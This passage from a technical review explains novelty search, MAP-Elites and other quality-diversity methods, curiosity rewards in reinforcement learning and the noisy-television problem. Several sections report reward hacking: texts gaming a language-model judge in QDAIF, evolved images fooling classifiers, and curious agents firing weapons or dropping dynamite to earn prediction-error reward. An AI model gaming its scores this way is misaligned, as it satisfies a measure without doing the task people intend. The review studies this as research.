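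Novelty search is the strongest historical case for rewarding distance alone, because it reliably solved a problem that rewarding progress almost never solved. *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) extends the work and also reports when the method fails. The distances are between places in a maze instead of embeddings, but the nearest-neighbour formula is the same one that programs use to score the novelty of research ideas.

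### Scoring a robot by where it ends up

A simulated robot has 400 time steps to reach a goal in a two-dimensional maze. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four more show roughly which way the goal lies. A small neural network converts these readings into turns and forward movement. To find a network that could steer the robot to the goal, Lehman and Stanley used NEAT, an existing evolutionary method that starts with very simple networks and gradually adds connections.

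With novelty search, the program repeats these steps:

1. Let a network steer the robot, and record the two coordinates of the place where it ends. These are its behaviour descriptor, the few numbers by which the search describes what a candidate does.
2. Find the k closest end points among the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they first appeared.
3. Average the distances to those k points to get the robot's novelty score.
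4. Add the robot to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold.
5. Copy networks with high scores and change the copies slightly at random.

If d₁ is the distance to the closest end point, d₂ the distance to the next closest, and so on, then

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Lehman and Stanley set k to 15, but this example uses three neighbours. Suppose robot A stops in a dead end 10 units from the goal, and the closest end points are 3, 4 and 5 units away. Its novelty is (3 + 4 + 5) / 3 = 4. Robot B stops 90 units from the goal, in a corridor that no robot has reached before, and its closest end points are 20, 25 and 30 units away. Its novelty is 25, so the program ranks B above A, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal would rank A above B.

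B's advantage is temporary. Once B and two of its offspring have ended in the corridor, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from them scores only 3, and robots that get farther score highest. The archive keeps the population from returning to places it has left and scoring highly there again. It doesn't have to be complete, though. When Lehman and Stanley limited it to the 250 most recent entries, novelty search solved their hard maze in all 40 runs.

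A separate check ends the run when a robot stops within five units of the goal, so the novelty score is not needed to identify a solution. The creativity tests, by contrast, use distance itself as the measure of creativity.

### When closeness to the goal misleads

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with two alternatives that used the same kind of network and the same settings. One favoured networks whose robots ended close to the goal, and the other chose networks at random. Each run allowed up to 250,000 attempts at the maze. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Herel, Zogatova and colleagues, 2022) later repeated the comparison between novelty and closeness using a simpler network with a fixed structure, and added a harder maze. The table shows how many runs of each method found a network that reached the goal.

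| Experiment | Runs per method | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and Stanley, medium maze | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Lehman and Stanley, hard maze | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Herel and colleagues, medium maze | 50 | 50 | 50 | not tested |
| Herel and colleagues, hard maze | 50 | 23 | 0 | not tested |
| Herel and colleagues, harder maze | 50 | 14 | 0 | not tested |

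The hard maze has dead ends that are close to the goal in a straight line, while the real route first leads away from it. A robot in a dead end scores well on closeness, and the search tends to discard small changes that bring it back out because they lower its score. Researchers call such problems deceptive. In the hard maze, closeness to the goal guided the search no better than chance.

Novelty search gets out of dead ends because a dead end soon stops earning high scores once many robots have ended up there. It also preserves stepping stones, which are intermediate behaviours worth building on even though they bring the robot no closer to the goal. For example, Robot B's network may be able to steer around a corner, and a modified copy could use that ability to get around the next one. Novelty search also needed fewer attempts on the medium maze, averaging 18,274 compared with 56,334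 for goal-based search.

Novelty search still beat goal-based search after Herel and colleagues' changes, but it solved the hard maze in 46% of runs instead of 98%. The original result therefore depended partly on the rest of the set-up. The robot's sensors and movements also differed.

Herel and colleagues' own method did better than novelty search, succeeding 35 times on the hard maze and 24 times on the harder one. It scatters items at random over the map and rewards only the first robot to reach each item. This still rewards reaching new places, but it requires no archive or neighbour distances. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) tested another relative of novelty search in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*. Their program uses earlier generations to predict where robots will end, and rewards those that deviate from the prediction. Both surprise search and novelty search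 outperformed goal-based search across four designed mazes and 60 generated ones.

Lehman and Stanley also found a benefit outside mazes, when they evolved networks to control a simulated two-legged robot. They described each network by the position of the robot's centre of mass at every second of a 15-second trial. Rewarding distance travelled can favour robots that fall as far forward as possible, which is a poor basis for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards different ways of falling until few new ones are left, and then staying upright becomes the easier way to do something new. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots from a search that rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance search travelled 6.8 metres.

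### Removing two outer walls

Both original mazes had closed outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them from the hard maze, robots could leave it and keep travelling over empty ground. Novelty search then reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs and goal-based search in 2 of 100, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They report no runs on this map that selected networks at random, so it is unclear whether selecting for novelty still worked better than that.

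In the closed maze, a robot can eventually end somewhere new only by getting past walls that stopped the others. Outside the maze, it can do so by heading off at a slightly different angle. Both earn a high novelty score, but only the first takes any skill at navigating a maze. The wandering robots score highly as easily as the random nouns did in the word test.

Suppose the closed maze measures 200 by 200 units, and an end point counts as new if it is at least 10 units from all earlier ones. The end points of a few hundred robots would fill the maze. An open area of 1,000 by 1,000 units has room for about 25 times as many, and 96% of it lies outside the maze. A search spread evenly over this area would spend nearly all its effort outside the maze, where there is nothing to find.

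*Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* argues that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like a uniform random search over behaviours. This can be much better than trying random networks, because many networks steer the robot to the same place, and a program cannot look up a network that reaches a chosen end point. But the chance of finding the goal then depends on the goal's share of the space, and removing the walls reduces that share.

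Novelty search may also make a population more evolvable, meaning better able to produce new behaviour through small changes. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) found that it favours candidates that are very mobile in the space of behaviours, even when that space has limits, and that this mobility makes the population more evolvable. On open ground, though, novelty search would presumably favour robots whose offspring scatter widely over the empty area.

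*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains and proposes letting people help guide it.

### Choosing which differences count

Walls limit where a robot can finish, while the descriptor determines which differences between robots are rewarded. Lehman and Stanley tested several descriptors on the closed hard maze, including one that recorded the robot's position 200 times during an attempt instead of once at the end. The resulting 400 numbers gave robots many more ways to differ, yet novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before. They suggested that NEAT helped by trying simple networks first, since erratic paths generally require more complex ones.

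They also made the descriptor less precise by laying a grid over the maze and treating all end points in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids with 40 runs each, and only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 attempts. The worst grid was four by four, which distinguishes just 16 behaviours. Runs with it took 117,107 attempts on average, about three times as many as runs with the exact position.

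A grid treats places as identical only if they are close together. Distance from the goal is a more harmful descriptor because it gives a robot in a dead end 50 units from the goal the same description as a robot 50 units away on the right path. If the search has already filled the dead end, the robot on the right path no longer looks new. When Lehman and Stanley rewarded novelty using this descriptor, the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, which was better than rewarding closeness directly but far worse than using the 400 numbers.

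Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, argued that giving two candidates the same description is useful if their descendants are equally likely to succeed, because exploring both would waste effort. If one candidate's descendants are more likely to succeed, a shared description can hide the better candidate.

They tested this on a 100-by-100 grid without a robot. Each candidate consisted of four points that started in one corner, and each mutation moved a point by up to three squares along each axis. A candidate succeeded if its first point reached the opposite corner, wherever the other three were. When the descriptor contained only the first point, novelty search needed 63,440 attempts on average. When it also contained two of the irrelevant points, 21 of 70 runs found no solution within two million attempts. With all three, 29 failed.

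Kistemaker and Whiteson then returned to the single relevant point and tried two ways of halving the number of possible descriptions. First they folded the grid along the diagonal from the start to the goal, so that positions on either side with identical prospects had the same description. The average fell to 27,427 attempts. When they folded it along the other diagonal instead, only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. This fold gives the goal corner the same description as the starting corner, so a candidate that has nearly reached the goal looks like one that has barely moved.

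The maze experiments suggest a different reason why the 400 numbers did little harm. In the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions correlated strongly with its final one, so recording them added little information, and describing a robot by eight positions worked about as well as using its final position alone. In the medium maze, where the correlation was lower, using only the final position worked better.

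A star-shaped maze was an exception. The correlation was only slightly higher than in the medium maze, but using the end point alone made the search much slower than using eight positions. Kistemaker and Whiteson found that many robots got stuck in narrow corridors, ending in nearly the same place after taking different paths. They suspected that the paths affected what the robots' offspring could do.

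These experiments suggest that irrelevant differences are a bigger problem for text embeddings than a large number of dimensions, which is not a problem in itself. An answer's length or rare words can affect its embedding much as the extra points in Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid affected a candidate's description.

### The knowledge behind the descriptor

Novelty search does not use the goal while it runs, but Lehman and Stanley knew the goal when they chose the descriptor. The task was to reach a place in the maze, and they described each robot by the place it reached, so a search that covers every possible description must find a solution. If they had used the direction the robot faced at the end, the search could have found plenty of variety without any robot leaving the starting area.

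Kistemaker and Whiteson concluded that a designer has to know which features of behaviour affect success, but doesn't need to know how. Writing a good step-by-step reward takes more knowledge than this, so novelty search can still be useful when nobody knows the route to a solution. But they warned that finding a good descriptor may be as difficult as solving the original problem. *Agent Spaces* (2021) likewise argues that the diversity novelty search achieves depends on the beliefs of the person who sets it up.

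Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, answer the objection that novelty search will get lost in a vast search space. They point out that it searches the space of behaviours, which usually has few dimensions by design, and not the much larger space of possible networks. This is a good defence of the maze experiments, but it doesn't automatically apply to a space that nobody designed for the task, such as a general-purpose text embedding.

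Designers can also have a program learn the descriptor, as in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021). This reduces the need to design the space by hand using prior knowledge of the task. It also makes novelty search more like scoring with embeddings, because someone has to check whether the learned distances reflect differences that matter.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is practical when the task itself restricts what a candidate can do, as walls restrict a robot's path and physics restricts how a two-legged robot can move. They doubt that it would suit pattern classification without artificial constraints, because that task has no comparable restrictions. Writing seems similar, since no such limit stops a program from producing nonsense.

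Even in a closed maze, behaviour can be new without being valuable. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that novelty search could continue long after a robot reached the goal, producing ever more complex networks whose robots end in slightly different places. A person watching would find this underwhelming. Novelty search also does not tend to improve a solution once it finds one, so they suggested using it to find rough solutions and then optimising those for performance.

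Whether novelty alone is enough depends partly on the purpose of the search. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) uses the nearest-neighbour formula and an archive to generate varied optimisation problems. Because variety is the goal, a high novelty score is close to the desired result, provided the chosen features capture the kinds of variety that matter.

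Researchers often add a second criterion when performance also matters. Lehman and Stanley later proposed setting a candidate's novelty to zero if it failed minimal performance criteria, which can speed up the search, according to Kistemaker and Whiteson. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) adds a performance objective because novelty search can do poorly when the space of behaviours is vast or includes dimensions unrelated to the task. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) distinguishes pure novelty search, which aims to collect new solutions, from a version that adds the novelty score to the objective to help the search escape deceptive dead ends.

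Other recent methods reward novelty only in candidates that are good enough. *SCOPE* (2026) evolves scoring programs that guide the search for solutions to combinatorial problems. It warns that maximising novelty alone could preserve programs that are different but consistently ineffective, so programs compete on novelty only after passing a quality check. *MGPO* (2026) describes a similar rule for protein design, measuring novelty against the three nearest neighbours. A new candidate can replace an existing one by being sufficiently more novel, but only if its reward is above a fixed minimum and not too far below the best in the population.

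## Keeping the best example of each kind

A minimum standard keeps the worst candidates out of a novelty search, but the search still rewards the rest only for being different. Quality-diversity search also makes candidates compete on quality, but only against others of the same kind. Lehman and Stanley proposed an early version in 2011 that rewarded a candidate for being novel and for outperforming its 15 nearest neighbours. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaced the neighbours with a grid. Their method, MAP-Elites, is simpler and has become one of the most widely used quality-diversity methods.

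### How the map fills up

The researcher chooses a quality measure and a few descriptors, then divides the range of each descriptor into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, and a cell holds at most one candidate. After placing some random candidates on this map, the program repeats four steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a slightly changed copy of its occupant.
2. Test the copy to get its descriptors and its quality.
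3. Find the cell that matches its descriptors.
4. Put the copy there if the cell is empty or if the copy is better than the occupant. Discard the loser.

Suppose a search for fast robots uses height and weight as descriptors, each divided into two intervals. The numbers below are the speeds, in centimetres per second, of the robots on the map after each event.

| Event | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy |
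|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program places three random robots | 50 | 30 | empty | 20 |
| A tall, light robot twitches along at 1 | 50 | 30 | 1 | 20 |
| A copy of it walks at 15 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| A light giant, three times as tall as any other robot, moves at 8 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| A shorter copy of the tall, light robot runs at 60 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 20 |

The twitching robot is useless, but it gets a place because its cell is empty, and it loses that place as soon as a better tall, light robot appears. Novelty search would rank the giant highly for its height. Here the giant falls into the same cell as the robot that walks at 15, and the program discards it because it is slower. In the last event, a descendant of a slow robot of an unusual kind became the fastest on the map, which shows the benefit of keeping such robots.

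Only the first candidate in each cell can therefore benefit from the cell being empty. In the maze without outer walls, robots could keep earning novelty by wandering farther, but on this map at most four robots can ever enter without beating a rival. The protection is weaker on a map with millions of cells, where most candidates may never meet a rival. A useless candidate also keeps its cell until a better one arrives there.

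The choice of summary statistic matters for the same reason. Coverage, the share of cells that are full, reaches 100% as soon as the twitching robot is added. The QD score is the total quality across all cells, so the twitching robot raises it only from 100 to 101, while the two later improvements raise it to 125.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to report whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a target pattern. The descriptors were each network's connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites outperformed an ordinary evolutionary search that rewarded only correct answers, even when Mouret and Clune compared only the best network from each run. They suspected that the task was deceptive, like the hard maze. They traced the ancestry of four networks on the map and found that the ancestors often came from distant cells.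 The paper was a preliminary draft, and they planned to redo all the experiments.

### When an image classifier supplies the kinds and the quality

Height and speed are easy to measure, but a search for interesting pictures has no such obvious measures. Two images of random static differ in almost every pixel, so a search that rewarded pixel differences could produce static forever. *Innovation Engines* (2015) proposes using a trained image-recognition network to identify the differences that matter. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (Lehman, Risi and Clune, 2016) describes the first such system. Its map had 1,000 cells, one for each category the network could recognise, such as "banana" or "basketball". The system scored an image in each cell by the network's confidence that the image belonged to that category. Many of the resulting images resembled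 creative depictions of real objects, and the work won an award at a university art show.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used the same set-up in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, hoping to evolve recognisable images, but most of the results were meaningless to people. They scored the images with AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs, and generated them in two ways. When each pixel could change independently, the images looked like static. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence across categories was 22%, but the best images in 45 categories scored at least 99%. When a formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition, median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence in natural photographs.

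Nguyen and colleagues judged that people would not have guessed an image's category without being told, though some images made sense once the category was known. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. An image needed only features that distinguish its category from the other 999, and these did not have to form a whole object. When the researchers removed some copies of a repeated feature, the classifier's confidence usually fell a little, so repetition often helped.

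Competition within each cell did not prevent this, because each new image replaced the old one by raising the network's confidence, whether or not it looked more like a baseball to a person. The resulting map was varied and full of high scores, as it would have been after a successful run.

Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images to the training data as a separate category, retrained the network and evolved new images against it. The median confidence fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had evolved with the same kind of formula, into the fooling category. It had partly learned to detect the drawing method instead of the lack of meaning. With a simpler network that recognised handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help.

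The other defence was to average the confidence of three networks with different designs. Evolution still produced images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories. Each network must be at least 70% confident for the average to reach 90%, so these images fooled all three.

Lehman and colleagues made a high quality score harder to get by evolving three-dimensional objects. They showed the network six views of each object and multiplied the six confidences. An object with a confidence of 0.9 from every side scores 0.53, but if the confidence for one view drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06. In a user study, people found objects with higher scores easier to recognise. So the score could still be informative, even though meaningless images had done well on a very similar one.

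### When a language model judges the writing

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applied MAP-Elites to short texts. One language model, prompted with a few texts from the map, generated new ones, and another rated them. For quality, the second model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text was a good story about a spy and a politician, and the probabilities of the two answers determined the score. For kind, it answered a question such as whether the story was a romance or a horror story, and the probabilities determined the story's position on a scale, which the researchers divided into 20 cells.

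The method clearly beat several simpler ones on the judge's scores. Bradley and colleagues then had six people, some of them co-authors, rate 140 texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two people rated each text from 1 to 5 and assigned it to a category. The table shows averages across three writing tasks, and its middle column combines quality with the number of categories the raters found in each set.

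| Method | Human QD score | Human quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites with AI judge | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Same prompt every time | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 |

These raters judged the search barely better than sending the same prompt repeatedly, and its individual texts slightly worse. But it beat the search for quality alone on both measures.

The judge was better at identifying a text's category than at rating the best texts. It agreed with a human rater about the category 73% of the time, as often as two human raters agreed with each other. Human quality ratings generally rose with the judge's scores, but not between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspected reward hacking, in which texts came to include phrasings that the judge scored highly but people did not like. MAP-Elites makes this more likely because it replaces a text only with a higher-scoring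 one, which pushes every cell towards the range where the score no longer tracks quality.

Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence of reward hacking. The standard version started from a few handwritten examples. When the researchers had a model write the starting texts instead, the judge's QD scores stayed roughly comparable, but the average human rating fell from 3.9 to 2.2. The handwritten examples had apparently kept the search among texts that people liked, which the score alone did not do.

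Bradley and colleagues also replaced the AI judge with embeddings in a task of writing opinions about vegetables and plant-based food. They placed each text on a scale from negative to positive according to whether its embedding was closer to that of a sentence such as "This is a positive opinion" or to that of its opposite. They measured quality as the text's cosine similarity to a description of the task. In all four versions they tried, people rated the texts from the embedding-based search lower than those from the search with the AI judge, with overall averages of 1.9 and 3.2. The highest-scoring texts closely resembled the task description, which gave them high similarity without making them good opinions.

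Rewarding closeness to a prompt can therefore be as easy to game as rewarding distance from it. The experiment does not show how well embeddings would work if used only to assign texts to cells, because the researchers replaced both measures at once. The experiment is also small, with five texts per version.

A later test used GPT-4 to produce poems in five genres and five tones. The QD score was 130 with evolution and 76 when GPT-4 wrote 200 poems without instructions about genre or tone. Evolution still left some cells empty, such as those for limericks, so the researchers added a randomly chosen genre and tone to each rewrite request. This did about as well as asking GPT-4 for new poems in random genres and tones, without evolution. When a cell has a name and the model can follow instructions, asking for an example of that kind may be enough to fill the cell.

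Naming the cells also determines in advance which differences count. When Bradley and colleagues used a scale from "hero spy" to "hero politician", many stories focused on the hero and had little interaction between the two characters.

Later work has tried getting descriptors from other sources and changing candidates in other ways. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) cites a method that infers descriptors from human feedback. Its own method evolves a prompt's embeddings instead of its words. *DEI* (2026) uses several language models to modify candidates, because each model tends to make different kinds of changes. The choice of descriptors remains a weak point, as in novelty search. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) notes that descriptors learned without supervision don't explicitly take the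 task into account.

### Filtering out near-duplicate programs

This kind of search suits programs better than stories, because a computer can run a program and measure the result. *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, calls quality-diversity a core component of systems such as AlphaEvolve, which use language models to modify programs repeatedly and keep the successful ones. When the quality score is reliable, the search can rely much less on embedding distance.

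*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) uses embedding similarity to avoid running nearly identical programs. After a language model proposes a change, the system embeds the part of the program that the model is allowed to change and compares it with the other programs in the same group. If the highest cosine similarity is 0.95 or lower, the system runs the program and scores it on the task. If it is higher, a language model decides whether the new program is meaningfully different.

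Lange and colleagues tested the filter on a geometry problem in which a program must fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. They compared using no filter, a filter that rejected every program above 0.95, and the same filter with a language model added as a judge. They report substantial gains from the embedding filter and only marginal further gains from the judge.

This is one of the few experiments that isolate the effect of an embedding distance, and the result favours using it, but the comparison covers only one task. It also doesn't show that embeddings are necessary, because it compared the embedding filter only with using no filter. A simpler check for duplicates, such as comparing the programs' text or results, might have saved as many runs.

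The filter can work without measuring originality. As with research ideas, rewording can get a copy past it. But a program with renamed variables gets the same score on the circles, so the copy wastes one run and gains nothing. Rejecting a good program may do more harm, since changing a single number can turn a poor program into a good one. This is a reason to keep the language-model judge, even if it made little difference on this task.

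Distance also has no role in choosing which programs to modify, so neither a strange program nor a renamed one gets an advantage from its embedding. Lange and colleagues' system weights each program by a performance term multiplied by 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of modified copies that program has already produced. If two programs perform equally well, one with no copies is five times as likely to be picked as one with four.

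### Searching for artificial life with image embeddings

In artificial life research, which studies lifelike behaviour in simulations, there is often no task to score. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, therefore used embedding distance as the goal. Their system, ASAL, embeds pictures of a running simulation with CLIP, a model that puts images and text into the same space. One of its searches looks for simulations that keep producing new sights. For each picture, the program finds the most similar earlier picture from the same simulation, then averages over time:

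open-endedness = average of (1 − highest similarity to any earlier picture)

They applied this score to a family of simulations that includes Conway's Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. For each count from 0 to 8, a rule specifies whether a dead square comes to life and whether a live one survives. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices and 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules, few enough to test them all.

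The Game of Life, famous for its complex behaviour, ranked in the top 5%. This is some evidence that the score tracks what people find interesting, but 5% of the rules is about 13,000, and nobody has shown that most of those are interesting. Kumar and colleagues found that the highest-scoring rules produced patterns that neither settled down nor exploded. A rule they picked using distances between raw pixels soon stopped changing much in CLIP's space, while the one picked with CLIP kept changing. That comparison favours CLIP because it measures both rules in CLIP's space, which was used to pick one of them.

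Another of ASAL's searches collects a varied set of simulations. It copies random members of the set with small changes and keeps the subset whose pictures lie farthest from their nearest neighbours. The search uses no quality score, so it is closer to novelty search than to MAP-Elites. It found snaking, circling and grouping in simulated flocks, and many forms resembling cells and bacteria in Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life.

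Kumar and colleagues repeated this search with CLIP, with another image model called DINOv2, and with raw pixels. They judged CLIP slightly better than DINOv2 at producing the kinds of variety people notice, and both much better than pixels. Only the embedding changed between these searches, but the researchers themselves judged the pictures and report no ratings from other people.

The simulations also partly served as a quality score by limiting what the search could find, much as walls limited where a robot could go in the maze. A simulated flock can only fly, and Lenia's rules tend to produce blobs and waves. Kumar and colleagues did not search for open-endedness in neural cellular automata, a more flexible family in which a neural network sets the rules, because they suspected it was too expressive and might not yield meaningful structure. They also point out that the most expressive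 system, one that could set every pixel of a video, would be useless for studying how complex behaviour emerges. With that much freedom, a search for distant embeddings could presumably find something like the fooling images.

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) went back to using targets. Gemma 3, a small Google model, took a video of a Lenia simulation and generated a description for the next simulation to match. The program then adjusted that simulation until CLIP placed its pictures close to the description. Over eight rounds from each of nine starting prompts, the patterns changed strikingly from one round to the next, but the open-endedness score rose by only 0.009 on average, because it compares pictures within a single simulation and doesn't measure variety between rounds.

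A version that also had to match all the earlier descriptions gave more coherent sequences, but its score rose by just 0.002, within the margin of error. In one run starting from "a flower", Gemma 3 proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds.

### Splitting the objective instead of measuring diversity

All these methods need somebody to decide how to measure differences. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) argue that a search can get past deceptive dead ends without measuring differences if it splits the goal into parts.

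One of their tasks was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit all 64 squares once. The usual score is the number of squares visited before the knight breaks a rule. Boldi and colleagues also counted the visited squares separately in each quarter of the board. Suppose two candidates have these counts:

| Candidate | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
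| A | 16 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 44 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 16 | 42 |

A search that uses the total always prefers A. Boldi and colleagues used lexicase selection, which puts the parts in a new random order each time it chooses a parent. It keeps only the candidates that are best on the first part and uses the next part to break ties. B becomes the parent whenever quarter 4 comes first, which happens a quarter of the time. The population therefore keeps candidates with different strengths, although nobody has measured how different they are.

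With the board split into 16 or 64 parts, this method found longer tours than MAP-Elites. On a deceptive robot maze, both methods eventually reached the goal, but the one with split objectives reached it faster. It also had higher QD scores on both tasks, even though MAP-Elites directly optimizes that score. Boldi and colleagues ran each method ten times with the same number of tests.

The choice of descriptor may explain part of the chessboard result. MAP-Elites sorted tours by the square where the knight ended. Its map was full throughout the search, so there were no new cells to reach, and it could encourage variety only by keeping tours with different end squares. A descriptor based on how the knight moved might have worked better.

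Splitting the objective also takes some knowledge of the problem. In the maze, Boldi and colleagues first divided the reward by location, the same information MAP-Elites used as its descriptor. They then divided it by time, so that progress early and late in a run counted separately. This did about as well at reaching the goal, which suggests that the parts don't have to match the descriptor when the aim is to solve a deceptive task. Dividing by time was less reliable for finding efficient routes to every part of the maze, and Boldi and colleagues recommend choosing the parts with the desired variety in mind.

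Their method also needs an objective that can be split. A knight's tour has one, but ASAL's search for varied simulations doesn't. That search is guided only by the distance between embeddings.

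## Curious agents and the noisy television

Embeddings can also supply rewards to programs that learn by acting. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. If the only reward is at the far end of a large maze, an agent that moves at random may never reach it, and so has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself for novelty, surprise or learning:

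total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The constant β sets the weight of the intrinsic part. Flaws in that part can lead to reward hacking.

### Rewarding prediction errors

Many curiosity rewards depend on how badly the agent predicted what it would see next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested a version that repeats four steps:

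1. A prediction network takes the current observation and the chosen action, and predicts the embedding of the next observation.
2. The agent acts, and an embedding network turns what it actually sees into a vector.
3. The agent's reward is the squared straight-line distance between the predicted vector and the actual one.
4. The prediction network trains on the result, so the same situation usually earns less next time.

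They tried this in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. The agents received neither the game score nor a signal that a game had ended, and the researchers used the score only to measure the agents' performance. Curious agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the embedding. In a separate test, Burda and colleagues put a reward at the end of a nine-room maze. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it, while those that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

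The game Breakout shows how curiosity can produce good play. The player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent already predicts well, so the agent earns more reward by keeping the ball in play. Burda and colleagues suggest that seeking novelty is a good way to progress because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones. Curiosity produces good play only if the environment links novelty with progress, as the closed walls did in novelty search.

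### Why noise keeps earning rewards

Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, and the network guesses p. Its average squared error is

½p² + ½(1 − p)² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

If a pixel is randomly 0 or 1 with equal probability, the network's best guess is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long it trains. If a pixel is always 1, a guess of 0.5 also gives an error of 0.25, but the error falls to 0.04 when the guess reaches 0.8, and then towards zero. The agent gets the same reward from both pixels at first, but eventually it gets a reward only from the random one.

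Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more experience can remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and remains. An agent should explore to remove epistemic uncertainty, but its prediction error includes both kinds. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) adds that errors can stay high because the network lacks necessary information, is too simple, or trains badly, so even something that isn't random can keep rewarding the agent indefinitely.

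The usual illustration is a television showing static, which would hold a curious agent's attention forever. Burda and colleagues put a television in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in some long runs the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently. The reward for reaching the goal was available in these runs, which presumably helped the agent leave the television.

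Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, removed that help. They built a grid of 900 cells, each of which showed the agent 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid every cell had a fixed picture, and in the other half the pixels changed at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured how well the agent's network predicted the fixed pictures. Its average error was 2.35 when the agent moved at random and 7.11 when it was rewarded for prediction error. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of √(200 × 0.25), or 7.07, so the curious agent had learned essentially nothing about the fixed pictures.

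### Why changing the embedding did not solve it

An embedding that left out the television would solve the problem. Burda and colleagues compared four ways of representing what the agent saw. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. A network trained to compress and reconstruct images did fairly well but was somewhat unstable. A network with fixed random weights did surprisingly well, and agents using it beat random play in 70% of the Atari games.

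The 75% figure came from inverse-dynamics features. A network learns these by predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive observations. This training encourages the network to encode what the agent can affect and ignore the rest, such as drifting clouds. But the agent can affect a television with a remote control. A sudden change of picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the training also encourages the network to keep the television in the embedding. Learning slowed with both these features and random ones.

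This can happen without an added television. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) tested inverse-dynamics curiosity in randomly generated mazes, using the simulator's standard actions. One action fired a weapon, and the agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. With no task reward, it scored 72 on a measure of the area covered, compared with 191 for an agent without curiosity. When they removed the firing action, the scores rose to 87 and 217. The curious agent now tended to stay close to walls with varied textures, where the researchers suspect small movements changed its view the most.

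*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports another natural trap, in the Atari game Bank Heist. Banks reappear in random places whenever the player's car leaves a maze and enters another, and the player can drop dynamite that explodes at unpredictable times. The agent learned to enter and leave mazes endlessly while dropping dynamite. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the agent's score rose even as it covered less of the maze, which made the score a misleading measure of exploration.

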